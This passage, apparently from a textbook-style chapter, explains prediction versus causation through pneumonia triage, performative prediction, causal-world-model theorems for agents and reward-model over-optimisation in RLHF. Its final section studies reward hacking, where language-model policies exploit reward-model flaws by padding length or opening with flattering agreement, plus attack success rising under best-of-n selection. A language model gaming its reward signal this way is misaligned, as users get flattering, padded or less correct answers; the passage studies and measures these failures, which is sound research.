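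Suppose a second hospital sends only 50% of patients with asthma to intensive care, and their risk there is 18%. An invariant method might now drop asthma as a predictor, which leads back to the random allocation in the table. The difference between the hospitals is more useful for estimating the effect of treatment. Raising the share in intensive care by 45 percentage points lowers the risk by 10.8 points, so intensive care lowers the risk by 10.8/0.45 = 24 points. If none of these patients went to intensive care, their risk would be 7.2% + 0.95 × 24 points = 30%, the correct figure for treatment at home.

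This calculation uses the hospital as an instrument, as in the discussion of anchor regression. It assumes that the two hospitals' asthmatic patients are equally ill, that intensive care has the same average effect in both, and that the hospitals do not differ in any other way that affects survival.

### Estimating the risk at home

If the records include each patient's treatment, an analyst can also estimate the risk separately for patients treated at home. This gives the right answer in the table because doctors there chose treatments without regard to severity, whereas real doctors do consider severity.

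Suppose half the asthmatic patients have mild pneumonia, with a 10% risk at home, and half have severe pneumonia, with a 50% risk. The average is still 30%. If nine out of ten of those whom doctors send home are mild cases, the observed risk at home is only 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. Severity is a confounder, a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Adjustment corrects for it by weighting each level of severity, z, by its share among all asthmatic patients:

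E[Y|X, do(home)] = Σ_z P(z|X) · E[Y|X, home, z] = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

Adjustment requires records of every confounder, and no test on the same data can confirm that none is missing. It also requires that some patients of every kind received each treatment. If 5% of asthmatic patients are sent home and a tenth of those are severe cases, only one in 200 asthmatic patients is a severe case at home. If doctors never sent severe cases home, the data could not show what would happen to them there. Adjustment should also use only measurements taken before treatment, because treatment can change later ones.

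If asthmatic patients also survive more often because they come to hospital sooner, that advantage will remain after the triage rule changes, so the model should keep that part of the asthma pattern.

Randomly assigning treatments removes the need to record confounders, because chance alone determines who goes home. The result applies to later patients only if they resemble those in the trial. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care is usually unethical, and few doctors would agree to send asthmatic patients home at random.

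A trial can instead choose at random which caregivers can use the model, then compare outcomes between their patients and those of the other caregivers. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) recommends this design. It measures the effect of the whole decision procedure, so a different threshold or different advice to doctors could change the result.

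### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions do not need any of this. Kleinberg and colleagues separate the two requirements with a derivative. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct effect of the action on the payoff. It can depend on Y, as an umbrella's value depends on rain, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the causal effect of the action on the outcome. An umbrella has no effect on rain and a rain dance has no direct payoff, so each decision depends on only one term. Pneumonia triage depends on both, because a bed has a direct cost and also changes the patient's chance of survival.

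Kleinberg and colleagues used hip and knee replacement for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, as their main example. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who will soon die of another cause. They used records of 98,090 operations to predict deaths between one and twelve months after surgery. They excluded the first month, when 1.4% of patients died, because the surgery could have caused those deaths. The problem is then close to pure prediction, provided surgery has little effect on later deaths.

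Among the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that period. In a simulation, giving their operations to eligible patients with typical risk avoided 10,512 futile operations and freed $158 million a year for patients who would benefit. But 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived had to wait, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. The simulation applied a model trained on surgical patients to people who had not had surgery. If doctors had declined to operate on some of these people because of frailty that insurance claims do not show, the model would underestimate their risk.

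In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms used in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They found that each algorithm produced large benefits and more than paid for itself, but they recommend further development and careful evaluation instead of treating the figures as a case for immediate expansion.

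### Models that change what they predict

When a prediction influences a decision, using the model can change the distribution it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues formalised this as performative prediction in 2020. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes deployment as an intervention in which the prediction is a cause of the outcome.

The performative risk of a predictor f is its expected loss on the data that result from using it:

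PR(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from D(f)

Ordinary risk uses a fixed distribution, whereas performative risk uses D(f), which depends on the predictor. A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk in its class. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other predictor on the data produced by its own use, so retraining leaves it unchanged. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes stability as a fixed point at which predictions match the outcomes of acting on them.

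Such a match can still be bad for patients. In the pneumonia example, suppose that doctors send a share p/0.30 of asthmatic patients to intensive care when the model predicts a risk of p, so nobody goes at p = 0 and everyone goes at p = 30%. The actual risk is then

0.30 − 0.24 · (p/0.30) = 0.30 − 0.8p

The original forecast of 7.2% leads doctors to send most asthmatic patients home, which raises their risk of death to 24.2%. A model retrained on those data predicts 24.2%, so doctors give more of these patients intensive care, and the risk falls to 10.6%. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles at 16.7% and is correct on average, but asthmatic patients die more than twice as often as they did before the hospital used the model.

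The optimal predictor instead forecasts p ≈ 27%, which minimises performative risk under squared error, although only 8.5% of patients then die. The exaggerated forecast gets patients into intensive care, and outcomes are easier to predict when deaths are rare. Minimising prediction error happens to save lives here, but outcomes would also be easy to predict under a policy that led to almost everyone dying. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be well calibrated after deployment and still have the highest possible performative risk.

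### Accuracy that rises while patients do worse

Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a single deployment without retraining. They call a model harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises.

Their example is a hospital that has given palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer and decides to reserve it for those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment, even though their tumours are the ones that respond to it.

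The effect on AUC follows from a short calculation. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and survive six months with probability s, while the other half have fast-growing tumours and survive with a lower probability f. For a model with one yes-or-no feature, AUC is the average of the share of survivors with slow tumours and the share of deaths with fast tumours:

AUC = ½ · [ s/(s + f) + (1 − f)/((1 − s) + (1 − f)) ]

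Withdrawing an effective treatment lowers f. The first fraction rises because its denominator shrinks, and the second rises because patients with fast tumours make up more of the deaths. So the AUC increases because those patients die sooner. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this holds for groups of any size, if the hospital previously treated everyone and the therapy does not reduce survival in either group.

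The table gives invented numbers for this case, for a drug that doctors have started offering to people at high risk of a heart attack, and for allocating beds by predicted risk in the pneumonia example.

| Use of the model | AUC before | AUC after | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw radiotherapy from fast-growing tumours | 0.60 | 0.71 | Survival falls from 50% to 40% |
| Give an effective drug to the high-risk half | 0.66 | 0.53 | Heart attacks fall from 20% to 11% |
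| Give beds to pneumonia patients without asthma | 0.52 | 0.42 | Deaths rise from 10.8% to 12.3% |

In the heart-attack example, the drug lowers the high-risk group's rate from 30% to 12%, close to the low-risk group's 10%. The model no longer separates the groups accurately because doctors have used its predictions to prevent heart attacks. A hospital that withdrew the model because its accuracy fell would harm patients.

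Calibration is more informative. The radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive, so it is no longer calibrated for them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed any group's outcome. A loss of calibration can therefore show that something changed, but the cause could be a change in the patients or in other treatments rather than the model's deployment.

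The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues cover one binary feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They do not show how common such harm is in practice, but they do show that monitoring accuracy alone is unsafe. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from US and European medicines regulators focuses on predictive performance after deployment. Hospitals would also need to track treatments and outcomes, ideally in a randomised comparison, because outcomes can change over time for unrelated reasons.

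### Whether robust agents must learn a causal model

These examples show that a model can predict well without causal knowledge. However, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that making good decisions under a wide enough range of shifts requires causal knowledge.

The agent is told which intervention has changed its environment and chooses an action to maximise a known utility. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best possible policy. An intervention can set any variable to a value, transform its value, or choose among such changes at random. For almost all environments that meet the assumptions below, an agent's optimal policies under all these interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate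 causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

The umbrella example shows how choices can reveal causes. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is at least 30%, and an agent indoors knows only how someone has interfered with the weather.

1. With probability q, someone makes it rain, and otherwise clears the sky. If rain has probability r₀ under a clear sky, its total probability is q + (1 − q)r₀. An agent that starts taking the umbrella at q = 22% must be acting as if r₀ = 10%.
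2. With probability q, someone prevents rain, and otherwise fills the sky with clouds. The probability of rain is (1 − q)r₁. An agent that stops taking the umbrella at q = 50% must be acting as if r₁ = 60%.

Together, the two switching points show that clouds raise the chance of rain from 10% to 60%. If forcing the villagers to dance never moved a switching point, the agent's policy would also imply that dancing does not cause rain. In their proof, Richens and Everitt similarly search for the mixtures of interventions at which the best action changes.

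The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- **Range of shifts.** The agent must do well under interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Success at five hospitals is far from enough.
- **Low regret.** A limit on worst-case risk is not sufficient. On the coloured digits, the classifier that uses only shape has the best guaranteed accuracy, but in the test environment it falls 15 percentage points short of the best rule.
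- **A complete set of variables.** The environment's description must include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them.
- **No fine-tuning.** The words "almost all" exclude special cases, such as a variable that changes how much the outcome varies but not its average.
- **No effect on the environment.** The action must not influence the outcome through other variables. This suits the umbrella but excludes pneumonia triage, where treatment affects survival.

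Richens and Everitt argue that telling the agent about the shift does not weaken the result, because adapting to an unknown shift is harder. They also point out that an agent may need causal knowledge it cannot acquire. If the training data cannot identify the causal model, no training method can produce an agent that is robust in this sense.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment. This makes the theorem relevant to treatment decisions, though it still requires the agent to adapt to many shifts.

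Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the range of shifts with a range of goals. If an agent achieves every goal of up to n successive steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, its policy determines each transition probability P in the environment to within

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 50% and δ = 10%, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points at n = 101 and 0.75 points at n = 10,001. An agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not have learned such a model. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole environment and never chooses actions at random.

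*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) removes the ban on random choices and requires only low average regret over a set of test goals. When the agent observes the whole environment and its actions count as interventions, we can still approximately recover the effects of those actions from its policy, but generally not counterfactuals. For pneumonia, we could recover the approximate death rates at home and in intensive care, but generally not whether a particular patient who died at home would have lived in intensive care.

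None of this shows that a deployed system has a causal model engineers could inspect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Richens and Everitt's theorem does not establish whether the agent represents the model internally, and that their method for extracting the model needs unlimited exact queries. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is less competent than required on the relevant goals, its policy can be compatible with more than one model of the environment.

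## Reward models for language models, where the predictor becomes a target

The pneumonia model changed the outcomes it predicted because doctors acted on its forecasts, an example of performative prediction. The same problem is stronger for reward models. A reward model predicts which of two answers from a language model a person would prefer, and developers then train that language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. This training also favours answers that the reward model overrates.

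### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Annotators read a prompt x and two responses, and mark the one they prefer (y⁺) over the other (y⁻). The reward model gives each response a single number, r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers y⁺ is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Scores of 2 and 1, for example, imply a probability of 73%. Training minimises

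−E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

averaged over the collected pairs. This is ERM with cross-entropy loss, so any feature that helps predict the annotators' choices lowers the risk. If people choose the longer response 60% of the time, length is such a feature, whether or not they care about length itself.

Developers use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model, called the policy, to maximise

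E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy, initial policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' responses, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

### A best-of-n example

Suppose each response has a quality q and a length l, which are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Its value to the reader is

V = q + 2l − l²

Longer responses are better up to l = 1, because they contain more detail, and worse beyond it. A linear reward model fitted to V by least squares on many ordinary responses gives the score q + 2l, apart from a constant. On new pairs of ordinary responses, this score ranks the more valuable one higher about 90% of the time, compared with about 68% for q alone.

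The table shows what happens when a developer keeps the best of n responses. Gains are relative to a randomly chosen response.

| n | Gain predicted by the score q + 2l | True gain | Average length | True gain when choosing by q alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | −0.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The length feature helps under light selection, but under heavy selection it makes the chosen response worse than a random one, even though the predicted gain keeps rising.

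Best-of-n sampling does not change how V depends on q and l, so this is covariate shift with a misspecified model, like the straight line fitted to X² earlier. A model with an l² term would solve the problem, but only about one ordinary response in 500 is as long as the average winner at n = 1,000, so the training data would contain little information about such lengths.

Reinforcement learning can also cause concept shift. Suppose that answers which begin by agreeing with the user are more often correct in the collected data. Agreement then predicts preference on held-out pairs too. Once the policy learns to begin every answer with agreement, agreement no longer indicates correctness.

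### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and kept 10% as a test set. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

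The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the penalty weight above. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

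The true value falls only if errors grow faster than the real gains, as the l² term does in the example. With random error alone, the true value would keep rising. For instance, if the proxy score were the true value plus independent normal noise of equal variance, half of any predicted gain would be real.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold model is a neural network with perfectly consistent preferences, so the effect may differ in size with human judges. The experiment does not identify which features the policies exploited.

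Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs.

### How much of the improvement was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined one likely cause, response length. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to train reward models and policies on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between conversations (RLCD). To separate length from other improvements, they compared the rewards of responses of similar length before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

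| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the initial policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the initial policy, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
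| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after balancing lengths in the training data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

A reward based only on closeness to a target length did about as well as the learned reward models. The win rates came from language models standing in for human judges, and these may favour long answers themselves. That could explain only part of the result, because on WebGPT the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight ordinary responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with description.

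Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often lowered reward-model accuracy by 7 to 9 points. But on Stack, the policy trained with the less accurate reward model beat the standard policy in 57% of comparisons, with answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was therefore a poor guide to which reward model made the better target. On RLCD, the policy trained with the balanced reward model won only 44% of comparisons, and that reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

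Singhal and colleagues also tried a change to the data that took fewer resources. They added pairs in which a rejected response was labelled as better than a response to a different prompt. This cut the correlation with length on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35 and raised accuracy by a point. The resulting policies did better than the standard one on Stack, about as well on WebGPT and worse on RLCD.

### Penalising dependence on a named attribute

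A reward model is counterfactually invariant to an attribute, such as length, if a response's score would stay the same had only that attribute been different. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, build this into training. It is hard to halve an answer's length and keep everything else fixed, so they enforce a consequence of invariance instead, which is that scores should be statistically independent of the attribute. They sort responses into bins by the attribute and minimise

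Bradley–Terry loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

summed over pairs of bins. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are the same. The developer has to name the attribute in advance and measure it in every response.

Independence is weaker than counterfactual invariance. Suppose a flattering phrase raises the score by one point on half the prompts and lowers it by one point on the other half. Scores can then have the same distribution with and without the phrase, even though adding it changes every score.

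The penalty can also be too strict. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." in front of the correct answer 80% of the time and in front of the incorrect one 20% of the time. A perfect judge of correctness would give higher average scores to answers with the phrase, so it would incur the penalty. A conditional version of the penalty avoids this by comparing scores separately among preferred and rejected responses.

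That may be why the conditional version worked better. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase on 93% of test prompts, compared with 63% with the unconditional penalty and 20% with the conditional one. This measures flattery but not correctness.

Wang and colleagues' main results do not include accuracy on ordinary held-out preference pairs. The closest evidence on any loss of accuracy comes from policies trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data where every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table gives their accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, averaged over three concepts per dataset.

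| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| IMDB | 74% | 88% | 58% |
| Amazon shoes | 67% | 65% | 82% |

The conditional penalty is best on two datasets but loses 16 points on IMDB, so a developer who picks the wrong version can do worse than with ERM. In a test of demographic discrimination, both versions reduced the average bias score with little effect on general quality. The test required a list of demographic terms sorted into 60 bins.

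*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies the idea to the policy. It varies the demographic details in a prompt, again specified in advance, and requires the policy's conclusions, recommendations and tone to stay similar. These are hard to compare directly, so it uses reward scores as a proxy. Equal scores do not guarantee equal treatment, since two different recommendations can earn the same reward.

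### Training on constructed pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reverses the requirement with Crome, a method that needs a list of the attributes that should matter but not the spurious ones.

1. A language model lists five attributes that determine quality, such as factuality and relevance.
2. It rewrites responses to be better or worse on one attribute, with as little other change as possible. Each rewrite and its original form a new preference pair.
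3. Pairs of responses also appear under an unrelated question, with a label that marks them as tied.

For a tied pair whose scores differ by Δ, the loss is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is lowest at Δ = 0. The ties matter because a rewrite that adds facts is usually longer too. Under an unrelated question the facts are useless but the extra length remains, so the tie teaches the reward model that length alone earns nothing.

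Srivastava and colleagues trained on about 60,000 original preference pairs plus the constructed ones. The table gives accuracy for Bradley–Terry models based on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds responses to other questions without naming any attributes. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench alters prompts and responses in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

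| Reward model | Ordinary held-out pairs | reWordBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 61.5% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 65.7% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 69.8% | 85.5% |

Crome loses 0.6 points of accuracy on ordinary pairs and gains 8.3 on altered ones. If future comparisons were a mixture of the two, its average accuracy would be higher once altered pairs made up more than about 7% of them. RRM achieves half of the gain without losing accuracy on ordinary pairs, so a large part of the benefit does not depend on the list of attributes.

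The method also depends on the language model that writes the pairs. In a version that compares two responses directly, using a weaker model to write the pairs lowered accuracy on reWordBench from 72.7% to 67.9%. Generating the pairs takes several model calls per original example, and the final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome under optimisation using best-of-n sampling. At n = 32, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the ordinary reward model's choice in 22%, with the rest tied. On harmful prompts, however, the rate of successful attacks rose with n for both models, though less for Crome. Between n = 2 and n = 32, it rose from 32.8% to 42.1% for the ordinary model and from 32.2% to 39.4% for Crome. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test, because a policy can learn to write responses that the initial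 model would almost never produce.

### Separating features without naming any

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names neither kind of attribute. The paper's reward model, CausalRM, divides its internal representation of a response into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. A second predictor tries to guess preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the representation so that this predictor fails. Two further training terms limit the information in each part and require the two parts together to reconstruct the original representation.

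This objective does not identify which predictive features are spurious. If longer answers win more often in the training data, length helps predict preferences, so the objective tends to move length into the part that determines the score. Fan and colleagues proved for linear models that one environment is not enough to find the stable features, and CausalRM has only one. The limit on information may remove some shortcuts, but the only evidence for this is experimental.

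That evidence is fairly good. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses, and to 30% of both in the test data. Average accuracy on the original dataset's test split fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and by 1.7 points for CausalRM. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but does not divide the representation, lost 4.0 points, so limiting information probably accounts for much of the protection.

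Ordinary accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.1% on mathematics and from 70.6% to 72.3% on dialogue, although it fell by 1.8 points on MATH, one of the two mathematics test sets. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, policies gave the correct final answer 74.0% of the time with CausalRM and 67.8% with the ordinary reward model. GoalRM, which like the ordinary reward model does not divide the representation, reached 72.5%.

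The mathematics results also show why a fixed length penalty can be wrong. The other reward models scored longer solutions lower, the opposite of the bias Singhal and colleagues found.

### Remedies that keep ordinary training

Developers can also keep the reward model as it is and limit how hard they optimise against it. In the worked example, stopping at n = 16 gives a gain of 2.0 and avoids the later fall. A KL penalty also limits optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping early. Once a policy had moved a given distance, its gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, average length on WebGPT fell from 230 to 120 tokens, but the new policies won only 43% to 45% of comparisons with the standard ones across the three datasets.

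Ensembles use the average or the lowest of several reward models' scores, which helps when the models make different mistakes. In the worked example, every model trained on enough ordinary responses would learn q + 2l, so averaging their scores would change nothing. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work by Eisenstein and co-workers in which ensembles reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of reward models.

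Fresh preference data address the shift more directly, because annotators judge the responses that the current policy produces. Suppose they compare responses selected at n = 100, whose average length is 2.2. A linear model fitted to those responses would give length a weight of about −2.5 instead of 2, so the next round of selection would favour shorter answers. If each round moves the policy only slightly, the weight on length reaches zero at l = 1, the best length. Fresh data therefore work well with limits on policy change. This approach requires people to label new pairs in every round, but they don't have to identify length as a problem.

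The number of labels needed is hard to predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the size of the preference dataset. New data also cannot correct a bias in the annotators. If people choose flattering answers over correct ones, new comparisons will repeat the error, but a penalty on flattery or a constructed preference pair can counteract it.

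The experiments by Wang, Srivastava, Yang and their colleagues all start from fixed preference datasets, so they do not show whether an invariance method works better than spending the same effort on new labels. Several of their clearest gains come from tests with shortcuts the researchers planted. Removing one known shortcut may not be enough in practice. In the 2024 study of direct training on preferences, a correction for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.
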